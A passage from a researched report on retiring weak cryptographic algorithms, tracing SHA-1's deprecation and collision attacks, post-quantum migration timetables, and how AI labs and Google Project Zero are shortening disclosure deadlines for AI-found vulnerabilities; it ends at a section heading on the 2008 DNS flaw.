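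The researchers had not broken SHA-1 itself. Dobbertin had achieved a comparable result for MD5 in 1996, and many vendors took years to respond. The 2015 result had a quicker effect, partly because it included an estimated price that many criminal groups could afford, and partly because the forum was about to make a decision that depended on that price. Tom's Hardware's *Chrome To Block Sites With New SHA-1 Certificates Next Year* reported that the estimate had also led browser makers to speed up their plans. CIO's *Google joins Mozilla, Microsoft in pushing for early SHA-1 crypto cutoff* described a proposal to stop trusting all SHA-1 certificates in July 2016 instead of January 2017, but the browser makers did not bring the date forward in the end.

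Some critics of the cutoff worried about people who could not upgrade. In December 2015 Facebook and Cloudflare argued that it would block tens of millions of people, many of them in poorer countries and using old phones, from encrypted websites. They proposed a special class of SHA-1 certificates that sites would show only to old browsers. The forum did not adopt the idea, and large sites had to decide for themselves how to serve these visitors.

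Worldpay, a British payment processor, had thousands of shop card terminals that could not check SHA-2 certificates, and before the ban it had failed to obtain the SHA-1 certificates it needed. In February 2016 Mozilla agreed to let Symantec issue it a few more. Browser makers then set up a formal procedure for such requests, which the American processors TSYS and First Data used later that year. Applicants had to publish the contents of each certificate before the certificate authority signed it, so that cryptographers could look for signs that someone had prepared a collision.

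These exceptions put more people at risk than the shops and their customers. The terminals relied on the same certificate authorities as web browsers, so if someone had slipped in a certificate prepared for a collision attack, the resulting forgery could have worked against any browser that still accepted SHA-1. The public inspection reduced that danger, but it was practical only because there were so few certificates. The browser makers could not have offered it to everyone who missed the deadline.

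### The last months on the web

From January 2016, Chrome showed an error for any SHA-1 certificate that a public authority had issued after the ban. By November, only 2.5 percent of certificates found online used SHA-1, according to AffirmTrust's *SHA-1 Deprecation 2017*. Less than three years earlier, Netcraft's survey had put the figure at 98 percent, and differences in method between the two surveys could hardly explain so large a drop.

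*SHA-1 Certificates in Chrome* (Whalley, 2016) announced the final step, in which Chrome would stop trusting the remaining SHA-1 certificates and warn visitors before they reached a site that used one. Chrome planned to make the change at the end of January 2017, and Firefox planned to do the same that month (InfoQ, 2016). Microsoft followed on May 9, when it began blocking these sites in Edge and Internet Explorer (Microsoft, 2017).

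Chrome had an optional setting that let companies keep using SHA-1 in certificates they issued for their own internal systems, and Microsoft's block did not apply to those certificates at all. Microsoft noted that some older hardware might need upgrading before it could use SHA-2. Signed software was harder to deal with than websites, because people may run a program for many years after its maker stops updating it. In November 2016, Microsoft reversed a change that had made its browsers treat some files with SHA-1 signatures as untrusted (Microsoft, 2016).

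### The first collision and its side effects

On February 23, 2017, about a month after Chrome's cutoff, researchers from CWI and Google published two PDF files with different contents and the same SHA-1 hash. They called the attack SHAttered. *Announcing the first SHA1 collision* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) reports that it took 2^63 hash computations, equivalent to 6,500 years on a single processor plus 110 years on a single graphics processor. SHA-1 was designed to require 2^80 computations, more than 100,000 times as many. In their paper, the researchers estimated that a patient attacker could rent the graphics processors for the larger part of the computation for about $110,000, which is within the range predicted in 2015.

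Google had achieved its aim of getting the web off SHA-1 before a public demonstration, at least for users of its own browser. But the narrow margin is not good evidence that defenders can time deadlines so closely. Google was working on both the browser and the collision, and the collision project had taken two years, so it knew far more than defenders usually do about when the first public collision would come. Microsoft's browsers did not block SHA-1 until nearly eleven weeks after the announcement.

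The danger was also smaller than with the forged MD5 certificate authority. SHAttered produced an ordinary collision, in which the two files begin the same way, and forging a certificate would normally require a chosen-prefix collision. But an ordinary collision was enough to deceive people with documents. Stevens and colleagues gave the example of two insurance contracts with very different terms.

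The team published the two files immediately but said it would wait 90 days before releasing code that could make more. The wait gave little protection, because within days other programmers had found that they could reuse the published pair to make new colliding PDFs without repeating the huge computation. The researchers who presented a forged certificate in Berlin in 2008 had made it harmless by giving it a date in the past. The SHAttered files had no such safeguard, and it is hard to see how a pair of ordinary documents could have one.

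The two PDFs also broke a code repository by accident. Developers of WebKit, the software that displays pages in Apple's Safari browser, added them to their repository as part of a test. The repository ran on Subversion, a program that used SHA-1 hashes to recognise duplicate files. Subversion treated the two PDFs as one file, and the repository stopped working properly. Subversion did not use SHA-1 for security, but its developers had assumed that two different files would never have the same hash. No known pair of files had violated that assumption until that week.

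### Detecting collisions as a stopgap

Along with the announcement, the team released a free tool that checks a file for signs that someone built it with a known collision attack. The tool needs only one of the two colliding files, so a service can reject a suspicious document without seeing the other. Google added this protection to Gmail and its office software. Stevens had earlier used the same approach to examine the signature in Flame.

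This made detection useful for systems that could not change their hash function quickly. The most important was Git, which most software developers use to record the history of their code. Git identifies every file and every change by a hash, and each change includes the hash of the one before it, so replacing the algorithm means giving everything in a project a new identifier. Git added collision detection to its SHA-1 code in version 2.13, released in May 2017. GitHub, the largest service for storing Git projects, had added detection that March.

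Moving Git to a new hash has taken much longer. Its developers chose SHA-256, a member of the SHA-2 family, and offered it as an experiment in October 2020. They stopped calling it experimental in August 2023 and plan to make it the default for new projects in version 3.0, which will not convert existing ones. In 2025 many of the services and tools that developers use with Git still supported only SHA-1, so a team that chose SHA-256 could be unable to share its work through them. Like website owners in 2013, Git's users have a better algorithm available but risk cutting themselves off from others by adopting it early, and no one has the power over them that browser makers had over websites.

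The detection tool recognises files made by known types of attack, but it might miss files made by a sufficiently different method. Someone who understands the new method would have to extend the tool, so defenders cannot have a detector for an attack that a lab withholds completely. But a public update to the tool could give attackers a hint about how the method works.

### The attack of 2020

In January 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin announced the first chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1 in the paper *SHA-1 is a Shambles*. They had spent about $75,000 renting 900 graphics processors for two months. They thought the same attack would cost $45,000 with better preparation and lower prices. The attack took about 2^63.4 computations, some 13,000 times fewer than Peteroy's figure for the best method of 2012.

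| Year | Attack on SHA-1 | Hash computations | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Collision, on paper | 2^69 | $25–38 million, to build a machine |
| 2012 | Collision, on paper | 2^61 | $2.77 million |
| 2015 | Collision, on paper | – | About $100,000 |
| 2017 | Collision, carried out | 2^63 | About $110,000 |
| 2020 | Chosen-prefix collision, carried out | 2^63.4 | $45,000 to $75,000 |

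The cost figures from Schneier, Netcraft, Tom's Hardware and the researchers themselves rest on different assumptions. The 2017 collision took about four times as many computations as the 2012 estimate, so theoretical estimates can understate the work required. The price of a collision still fell by a factor of several hundred in fifteen years, mostly before anyone had produced one.

Public websites were no longer a target, so Leurent and Peyrin demonstrated the attack on PGP, a system for encrypting and signing email. PGP users sign each other's keys to confirm who owns them. The researchers made two keys with different identities, and a signature on one was also valid for the other. This would have let an attacker impersonate someone else.

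The researchers had contacted the developers of affected software in advance. GnuPG, the most widely used free version of PGP, released an update in November 2019 that ignored recent SHA-1 signatures on keys. The researchers also notified CAcert, a volunteer-run certificate authority that still had many SHA-1 signatures in use, and the developers of OpenSSL, who discussed refusing such signatures by default. In February 2020 the developers of OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to control servers remotely, cited the low price of the attack when they announced plans to turn off a signature method based on SHA-1. They turned it off in September 2021, after giving users a year and a half to prepare.

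Each of these projects could protect its own users, because its own program decided whether to accept the signature. But fifteen years after Wang's attack, the researchers still had to ask projects one by one to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures. The browser deadlines had applied only to certificates, and developers outside the US government had no binding deadline for other kinds of signature.

### What remains until 2030

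NIST (2022) cited Leurent and Peyrin's paper when it announced that it would end the remaining approved uses of SHA-1 by December 31, 2030. After that date, the federal government will not buy cryptographic products that still use SHA-1, which gives manufacturers a commercial reason to comply. They had eight years to submit updated products for validation, but NIST advised them to submit early because applications often pile up before a deadline.

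*Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, an October 2024 draft (Barker and Roginsky, 2024), treats new SHA-1 signatures as already forbidden and requires other new uses, such as authenticating messages, to stop by the end of 2030. Agencies may still use SHA-1 afterwards to check old signatures and process old data, but by default their software should give such data no more trust than unprotected data. That is a severe rule for archives, because most old SHA-1 signatures are probably genuine.

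The deadline also affects DNSSEC, the system that signs the internet's address records, because it allows signatures that use SHA-1. Dutch .nl domain operator SIDN's *NIST fully retires the SHA-1 hash function* advised owners to check whether their domains needed a newer algorithm.

AI models have so far done little to weaken SHA-1. In July 2026 Anthropic mentioned in passing that Claude Mythos Preview had improved an attack on it by a factor of less than ten, and called the gain "fairly limited". A gain of that size removes at most about three bits of security. It would have mattered in 2012, when a collision cost millions of dollars. Researchers have since produced both identical-prefix and chosen-prefix collisions for the price of a car, so defenders already have enough reason to stop using SHA-1.

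### Why the web moved first

Windows had supported SHA-2 for more than five years when Netcraft found SHA-1 in 98 percent of certificates, so the web did not stay on SHA-1 for lack of a replacement. Attacks on SHA-1 had been getting easier since 2005, and that trend does not explain well why sites switched when they did. They switched after a handful of browser makers announced a date on which sites still using SHA-1 would stop working, and warned the owners in a way that customers could see. It helped that certificates expire, so most owners only had to choose a different option at their next renewal. The browser makers might have acted earlier, but probably not by many years, since a strict rule in 2008 would have cut off a large share of Windows XP users.

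Card terminals have none of these advantages. A customer cannot see which hash function a terminal uses, and its owner may be unable to update it. Browser makers could have cut off companies' internal systems, unlike card terminals, but chose not to. That choice was defensible because a company that keeps SHA-1 for its own certificates mainly endangers itself, while a public authority that keeps it endangers everyone. But it left many companies with no deadline for the systems they were least likely to have inventoried.

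No malicious use of a SHA-1 collision is publicly known, although Flame shows that one could have gone undetected. Most of the people who replaced SHA-1 on the web needed only a deadline, not an understanding of the attack. The forum's members needed more in October 2015, when they had to weigh the cost of the attack against the needs of customers who were not ready. They could rely on the researchers' estimate of that cost because other cryptographers could read the work behind it. An AI lab that published a similar estimate but withheld the method would need another way to make it believable.

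## How long defenders need

Before deciding what to publish and when, a lab that has found an attack has to estimate how long users would take to replace the algorithm. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), a draft report for NIST, reports that an algorithm has historically taken 10 to 20 years to go from a published standard to full use. Some changes have been much faster. VeriSign moved RapidSSL from MD5 to SHA-1 within hours, and public websites left SHA-1 a little over three years after Microsoft set a date. Both were fast because other people had already done most of the work needed for the change.

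### The steps of a migration

Replacing an algorithm everywhere takes seven steps:

1. Each organisation makes an inventory of where it uses the old algorithm, including inside products it has bought.
2. Standards bodies choose a replacement and write it into the protocols.
3. Developers add the new algorithm to cryptographic libraries.
4. Manufacturers release software and hardware that support it.
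5. Laboratories test those products, where government or industry rules demand it.
6. Operators install the products, obtain new certificates and replace equipment that nobody can update.
7. Everyone stops accepting the old algorithm.

Some of this work can overlap. Defenders can begin an inventory before a replacement exists, and developers can write and test code while a standard is still a draft. Developers evidently did this for post-quantum cryptography. NIST published its standards in August 2024, and by the start of 2025 the new algorithms protected 29 percent of the traffic that Cloudflare measured, according to BetaNews' *Cloudflare report shows how AI bots, encryption, and growing attacks shaped the internet in 2025*. That would hardly have been possible if browser makers had waited for the final standards.

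The later steps have to happen in order. A laboratory can't test an unfinished product, and a website can't use a new kind of certificate until authorities issue it and browsers trust it. Older systems may need another upgrade first. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) summarises the NSA's December advisory, which puts a move to TLS 1.3 directly after the inventory. TLS secures web connections, and standards developers are adding post-quantum key agreement only to version 1.3. About 6 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic still used version 1.2 in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026).

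Testing delays mainly those who sell to governments. Manufacturers tend to apply for validation at the same time, and they may have to apply again after changing their code. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, which directs NIST to speed up its validation programme (Federal Register, 2026).

Installing the new algorithm and switching off the old one are usually the slowest steps, as they were when the web left SHA-1. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) gives an example from the US government. The White House budget office told agencies to protect their domains with DNSSEC by December 2009, and they had guidance and a pilot project to practise on. Nearly seventeen years later, NIST can still find federal domains without it.

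Many organisations have not even finished the inventory. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how 24 of them were preparing for post-quantum cryptography. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reported that none had fully followed the three practices the office looked for, and that the gaps included inventories, expertise, funding and testing plans.

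With encryption, two computers are protected as soon as both have the new algorithm and choose it. With signatures, however, Hurst points out that if an attacker can forge certificates under an authority's old top-level certificate, every computer that still trusts that certificate is exposed, even if it also trusts the replacement. An operator could therefore complete six of the seven steps and still be as vulnerable to forgery as before.

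### What MD5 and SHA-1 took

The intervals in this table start from the first published attack on the full algorithm. For MD5, the removal date is the day the last large certificate authority stopped signing with it, because browsers stopped accepting it later and at different times.

| Event | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| First attack on the full algorithm | August 2004 | February 2005 |
| First published collision | August 2004 (at once) | February 2017 (12 years) |
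| First public demonstration of a forged identity | December 2008 (4 years) | January 2020 (15 years) |
| Removal from public websites | December 2008 (4 years) | January to May 2017 (12 years) |
| Official end | 2011, for signatures (about 7 years) | End of 2030 (26 years) |

Public websites stopped using SHA-1 almost three years before anyone demonstrated a practical forgery, but only because the attack took so long to develop. If SHA-1 had weakened as fast as MD5, forgery would have become practical in 2009, more than four years before Microsoft announced its deadline. Some systems also keep using a hash function long after its official end. RADIUS still depended on MD5 twenty years after the first collision.

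The most useful interval for planning is probably the one from Microsoft's announcement in November 2013 to early 2017. The web took just over three years to switch, even though it was unusually well placed to do so. The same change might go faster today because certificates expire sooner and software renews many of them automatically. Systems outside the web will usually need longer.

### Mosca's inequality

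Michele Mosca, a Canadian researcher in quantum computing, proposed a test of whether a migration is starting early enough. Let X be the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the number of years the migration will take, and Z the number of years until someone can use an attack. If X + Y is greater than Z, attackers will be able to read some of the data while it still needs to be secret.

Suppose a message sent t years from now must stay secret for X years, and an attacker who records it can read it from year Z. That is too early if t is greater than Z − X. Messages sent after year Y use the new algorithm and are safe, so the exposed messages are those sent between year Z − X and year Y, a period of X + Y − Z years. If X is greater than Z, that period began in the past, and even an instant migration would come too late for some of the data.

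Moody and colleagues use the inequality for quantum computers, but the same arithmetic applies to an attack that runs on ordinary computers. If a lab is withholding such an attack, Z is the time until somebody else finds it or the method leaks. Nobody can know Z in advance, so defenders can only calculate with several possible values.

For signatures that prove identity at the moment of a connection, X doesn't matter. An attacker who learns to forge them in 2035 can't go back and impersonate a bank in 2030, so Y only has to be less than Z. Moody and colleagues write that login systems can keep using the old algorithms until an attack becomes available, and must then disable them. This assumes that defenders will find out about the attack in time. Microsoft didn't learn that someone could forge its update signatures until Flame had used a forged one.

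Most organisations planned their move with quantum computers in mind and put encryption first, because adversaries can record traffic today and decrypt it later. An attack that runs on an ordinary computer could come with much less warning. Hurst notes that if such an attack made it practical to forge signatures, an attacker could immediately impersonate a server or sign a software update. Signatures also take longer to replace than encryption, because certificate authorities, browsers and servers all have to change. That delay uses up much of the time defenders gain from not having to count X, the time data must stay secret.

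### A bank and an electricity meter

Suppose a bank must keep its customers' data secret for ten years (X), needs five years to migrate (Y), and faces an attack that will be usable in eight years. These numbers are invented but plausible. X + Y is 15, which is seven more than eight, so seven years of traffic are exposed, from two years before today to five years after. If the bank can migrate its connections with customers within one year, only three years of traffic on those connections are exposed. The two years of traffic already sent will stay exposed however fast the bank migrates, because someone may have recorded it.

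With the same numbers, the bank's signatures are safe because it finishes migrating three years before anyone can forge them. If the attack arrived in three years instead of eight, criminals could forge payment instructions for two years, and the bank would have to suspend some services or find another way to check the instructions. The bank should start with the connections that carry long-lived secrets, but it can't leave signatures until that work is done, because it doesn't know how soon the attack will arrive.

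Suppose an electricity meter has a fifteen-year life, and the code that checks its software updates is permanent and accepts only an old signature algorithm. A utility that installs the meter in 2027 will keep it until 2042. If the manufacturer needs until 2030 to redesign the meter and sells the old model in the meantime, the last ones will stay in service until 2045. If forgery becomes practical in 2035, the first meters would accept forged updates for seven years and the last for ten. A bigger migration team wouldn't help, because no update can change the checking code. The utility could replace the meters early, or turn off remote updates and send technicians to every house.

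Choosing a different meter is far cheaper than replacing hardware later. Moody and colleagues advise manufacturers to require quantum-resistant signatures in any device of this kind that may outlast the old algorithms. The NSA (2026) warns that buyers who go without this protection may later have to pay for new hardware. Hurst suggests asking the seller to demonstrate how the device changes the algorithm that checks its updates. If the change would require a new circuit board, the buyer can still choose another meter.

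### The post-quantum timetable

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in final form in October 2026, deprecates RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 and disallows them after 2035. The five years in between are meant for older technology and lower-risk systems. During that time, data owners may keep using the old algorithms if they accept the risk.

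For RSA with 2048-bit keys, this schedule is looser than NIST had planned. Its earlier guidelines would have forbidden those keys from January 1, 2031. The 2024 draft changed the ban to deprecation because users would be moving to post-quantum algorithms in the same years, presumably to spare them two migrations in a row. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), the final report extends the deprecation to longer keys.

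Executive Order 14412 sets earlier dates for federal systems that agencies rate as high-value or high-impact. These systems must use post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. Regulators are supposed to propose a rule by December 19, 2026 that would require many federal contractors to meet NIST's standards by the end of 2030. The order's text does not set a 2030 deadline for other federal systems, although *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that it moved the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030.

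Under separate NSA rules, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027, though equipment already in service can stay longer. In the United Kingdom, the National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations with valuable data or critical systems to finish their most important migration work by the start of 2031.

Some companies have set themselves much earlier dates. Anthropic and OpenAI say they will migrate their own systems in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner. Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI. Google's target is 2029.

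| Date | Who | Goal or requirement |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | US national security systems | Quantum-resistant algorithms in new purchases |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Own systems migrated |
| End of 2027 | Cloudflare | Own systems migrated |
| 2029 | Google | Own systems migrated |
| End of 2030 | Most sensitive US federal systems | Post-quantum key agreement |
| End of 2030 | Users of NIST standards | RSA and elliptic curves deprecated |
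| End of 2031 | Most sensitive US federal systems | Post-quantum signatures |
| End of 2035 | Users of NIST standards | RSA and elliptic curves disallowed |

The official dates may change. On December 3, NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their transition, starting with critical and high-risk systems. It also said that NIST and other cryptographers urgently need to re-evaluate their projections, given how quickly AI is improving the tools for analysing algorithms.

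Anthropic and OpenAI know what they found, but the schedule they have set themselves, less than seven months, is only weak evidence of how soon they expect trouble. Both companies hold secrets that foreign governments would like to have, so they would have reason to move early in any case. Most of their systems are also only a few years old, which lets them keep to a schedule that a power company could not match.

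### How much has moved

The web's move to post-quantum encryption is well ahead of the official timetable. *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* reports that 57 percent of all requests to Cloudflare, including those from automated programs, used post-quantum key agreement in the third quarter of 2026, up from 32 percent a year earlier. Among connections made by people, the share is 73 percent, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). The share rose this fast because browser and server makers changed their default settings, which most users didn't notice.

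The growth has slowed. The share of all requests rose by almost 15 percentage points between September 2025 and January 2026, but by less than 10 over the next eight months. Many of the remaining requests probably come from old devices and rarely updated programs.

Cloudflare carries a large part of the web's traffic, but its figures cover only the traffic it handles, and only part of that traffic's route. Cloudflare usually sits between the visitor and the website's own server. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) explains that the connections on either side are separate, so a visitor's browser may use post-quantum key agreement with Cloudflare while Cloudflare uses an older method to reach the site. The figures exclude office networks, payment links and industrial equipment.

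The move to post-quantum certificates has barely started. Of the new certificates in public logs in July 2026, 50.3 percent used RSA and 49.7 percent used elliptic curves, so no other kind had a measurable share. Artemis, a security company, told gHale that 95 percent of its customers' certificates use RSA with 2048-bit keys and none are post-quantum. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue a new kind of certificate by the end of March 2027. Until browsers trust such certificates and reject the old ones, the connections in the 73 percent will still rely on older algorithms to prove that the website is genuine.

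### The cost of rushing

Hurried changes to cryptography can cut people off from websites, as happened to some schools and businesses when Chrome dropped MD5. The move to post-quantum algorithms is a much larger change. The new keys and signatures are bigger, so some protocols need redesigning and some hardware won't have the capacity for them. Moody and colleagues expect developers to rewrite code and test it extensively.

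New code also contains new mistakes. Even when an implementation computes the right answer, an attacker can sometimes work out a key from how long the computation takes or how much power it uses. Implementations of the older algorithms have been attacked this way and repaired for decades. A bank that rushes to install an immature library as protection against an attack nobody can yet carry out might expose itself to one that a competent criminal could use soon.

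For most web traffic, these risks are smaller than the risk of waiting. An operator can usually reverse a change that causes an outage, and developers can fix a bug in days, but nobody can take back traffic that an adversary has already recorded. More than half of Cloudflare's requests already use post-quantum key agreement, so it is no longer experimental.

In a hospital or a power plant, though, an outage can injure people and each change may require new safety tests, so it makes more sense to buy only suitable equipment from now on and to protect old machines by keeping them off outside networks until their replacement is due. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3072-bit keys, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet upgrade.

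Even after the December warning, the UK centre recommends a "measured approach" for most users and also tells them to improve their general security. If an organisation hasn't installed last year's patches, attackers have easier ways in than breaking its cryptography, and it may have only one team to fix both problems.

Starting late makes a migration riskier, because an operator who waits for a working attack has to make in weeks the same changes that one with five years could test and schedule for when few customers are online. Hurst, who has run such migrations, expects that by the time everyone agrees an attack is practical, defenders will wish they had started years earlier. An early warning without technical details can therefore make the migration safer as well as faster, if people believe it.

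### Making the next migration shorter

Crypto-agility, the ability of a system to change its algorithms quickly, shortens several of the seven steps. An organisation that keeps its inventory up to date can skip the initial search. The executive order calls for CISA to publish guidance by March 2027 on a cryptographic bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the algorithms in a product. Many network protocols already let two computers choose from several algorithms, so operators can introduce a new one without cutting off computers that don't support it.

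Hardware needs spare capacity too. The NSA asks for enough processing power and memory to run algorithms that do not exist yet, which means paying for capacity that may never be needed. Hurst adds that operators should practise changing algorithms in working systems before an emergency forces them to. Supporting several algorithms also creates a risk, because an attacker may be able to trick two computers into using the weakest one that both still accept. An agile system must therefore be able to drop an algorithm as easily as it adds one.

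It helps to have a second replacement ready. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on the mathematics of lattices. Anthropic has published research on lattices, which Otto reports poses no practical threat but left the company "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. NIST assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. It has standardised SLH-DSA, a signature algorithm that relies on hash functions, and in 2025 it chose HQC, an alternative to ML-KEM that does not use lattices. If an attack broke ML-KEM and ML-DSA, defenders wouldn't have to wait years for someone to design successors.

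Hybrid schemes protect users while it is still unclear which algorithm to trust, so operators can adopt a new one early. In hybrid key agreement, two computers run an old method and a new one, join the two secrets, and derive their shared key from the combination. An attacker has to break both methods to get the key. A hybrid of SIKE and an elliptic curve would have stayed as strong as the elliptic curve when researchers broke SIKE on a laptop. In Mosca's terms, Z runs until the second break instead of the first, and the first break warns defenders to replace the broken method.

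Signatures can work the same way if the verifier requires both to be valid. A device that accepts either one is only as safe as the weaker algorithm, and a device that supports only the old algorithm gains nothing. Hybrids also make software more complicated, which brings back some of the risks of new code. Moody and colleagues expect hybrids to be temporary, so most users who adopt one will have to migrate again, to post-quantum algorithms alone.

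## Disclosure deadlines and why they fit mathematical flaws badly

Researchers who find a security flaw often publish it within 45 to 90 days of reporting it. They developed these deadlines for bugs that one company or project can fix. AI labs have written similar rules for the bugs their models find, and in November 2026 Google and Anthropic both announced shorter deadlines. Such schedules do not suit a design weakness in a widely used algorithm, because replacing the algorithm takes years. However, the history of MD5 and SHA-1 gives little reason to think that users will replace a weak algorithm without a deadline.

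### From private report to public notice

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw first reports it privately to the vendor, meaning whoever maintains the product. The finder publishes the technical details later, usually with the fix or some weeks after it. Both sides agree to keep the flaw secret until then, a period called the embargo. If the vendor doesn't answer, or if many vendors have the same flaw, the finder can ask a coordinator for help. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University.

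Researchers and vendors have long disagreed about who should decide when the embargo ends. Supporters of full disclosure publish everything at once because they assume attackers may already know about the flaw and believe users should too. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, cites a survey of about 400 researchers in which only 4 percent practised full disclosure and 92 percent practised some form of coordination.

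The opposite approach leaves the decision to the vendor. Google Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding flaws in widely used products, reports that the company's researchers tried this for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. A vendor has little reason to hurry as long as only it and the finder seem to know about the flaw.

As a compromise, a fixed deadline gives the vendor time to prepare a fix, but the finder publishes when the time runs out, whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC introduced a 45-day limit in October 2000 and still uses it (CERT/CC, 2000). Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation, so a shorter limit wouldn't help. It also warns that if nobody discloses flaws responsibly, frustrated finders will publish them to force vendors to act.

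Project Zero chose a disclosure deadline of 90 days. By July 2025 it had applied that deadline to 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 without a fix. One vendor had become 40 percent faster at responding, and another had doubled the frequency of its security updates. The team argued that publishing the unfixed flaws did little harm, because each report usually described only one part of what an attacker would need and a fix tended to follow soon after.

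### Shorter deadlines

From 2021, Project Zero gave users an extra 30 days to install a fix before it published the details. In July 2025 it also began to announce each report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. Willis (2025) explained that these notices would name the vendor, the product and the deadline but give no technical details, so that each would be "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". They were meant for companies that build on other firms' components, such as phone makers that use another company's chip, because fixes often reached them slowly. The team was still updating its list of notices in November 2026.

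That month the team dropped the extra 30 days. Silvanovich (2026) wrote in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers with AI models can work back from a patch to the flaw almost immediately, so secrecy after a patch only gives users a false sense of safety. Attackers are also more likely to find the same flaw on their own. The deadline will therefore fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. Project Zero is lowering it gradually because vendors had warned that they might stop trying if they could not meet a deadline.

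Anthropic published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) three days later. For flaws it reports on or after January 1, 2027, Anthropic will cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for the most serious ones and 45 for the rest. It gave the same main reason, that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic will still generally wait 30 days after a patch before it publishes full details, although Project Zero now considers such a delay pointless.

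OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadlines. The company usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it may publish without it in some cases, such as when attackers are using the flaw, or when the vendor does not respond or is unlikely to act. This is close to the approach Google abandoned, although OpenAI keeps the right to overrule a slow vendor.

The labs also have rules for checking and reporting what their models find. At OpenAI, a security engineer reviews every report that comes from an automated system. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says that a human researcher will generally have confirmed each finding. Anthropic labels reports that originated with AI, includes a possible patch where it can, and tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. Google's AI bug-finding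 project, Big Sleep, joined Project Zero's 2025 trial of early notice.

| Organisation | Normal deadline | If attackers already use the flaw | If a fix takes unusually long |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Probably shorter | Longer if a standard must change |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | 7 days | Rare exceptions |
| Anthropic | 90 days; from January 2027, 30 or 45 | 7 days | Agreed with the vendor |
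| OpenAI | None | May publish without consent | No deadline to extend |

### More bugs than anyone can fix

Deadlines are getting shorter while maintainers fall further behind. By November 2, 2026, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, according to Anthropic's public dashboard. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, and as far as it knew, maintainers had patched 629, or about 12 percent.

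That percentage overstates the problem somewhat. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic had sent 3,225 of them directly to maintainers without the outside firms' check, so some may be false alarms. But most of the possible flaws had not reached a maintainer, because people still have to review them and can't keep up. Project Zero has seen a similar increase. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

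Anthropic has also let its own 90-day deadline pass for some serious flaws, which it has not yet published, and is giving the software's maintainers another 30 days. A lab that hesitates to enforce a deadline for ordinary bugs will probably hesitate much more over an attack on an algorithm that banks depend on.

The backlog also leaves less time for migration, since the developers who fix bugs in cryptographic libraries often have to add and test new algorithms too. The fixed bugs on Anthropic's list include several in such libraries, among them OpenSSL and wolfSSL. One was in libgcrypt's code for ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature algorithm.

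### When many vendors share a flaw

The international disclosure standard, ISO/IEC 29147, offers limited help with flaws that affect many companies. FIRST notes that the standard mainly addresses vendors and concentrates on cases where one finder reports to one company. FIRST's own guidelines for the harder cases recommend a "reasonable embargo period" without specifying a number of days, and suggest using a coordinator when there are many vendors.

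It also describes a middle course between secrecy and full disclosure, in which the finder or vendor announces that a flaw exists, how bad it could be and when details will follow. In April 2016, for example, OpenSSL's developers gave users five days' notice of a release that would fix several serious flaws, so companies could have staff ready before attackers had the details to study.

A secret becomes harder to keep as more people learn it. If each of n parties independently has a probability p of leaking it, the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)^n. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* uses a p of 1 in 1,000 for illustration. The chance that the secret is kept is then 99 percent with 10 parties, 90 percent with 100, and 37 percent with 1,000. When researchers found a flaw in Log4j, a component of many Java programs, CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors. With the same p, a secret shared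 with that many parties would have a 19 percent chance of being kept.

According to working-group notes from the US telecommunications agency NTIA (2015), an unnoticed leak is worse than a public one because defenders keep waiting while attackers use the flaw. The notes also describe pressure on companies to wait for the slowest vendor, since those that protect their customers early may reveal the flaw and fear being left out of the next embargo.

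For these reasons, Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with anyone except the vendor. OpenAI favours telling more people early. In October 2026 it proposed a five-stage plan based on two months of work on serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), maintainers would first prepare a fix with the researchers, then give a head start to organisations that can protect others, such as hosting companies. They would next bring in governments, then a wider group of operators, and finally publish guidance once the patch is out. OpenAI would choose the early recipients by their protective role, the time they need and their ability to keep a secret, but would leave the final decision to the maintainers. It has asked for advice on how long the embargo should last.

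### The DNS flaw of 2008

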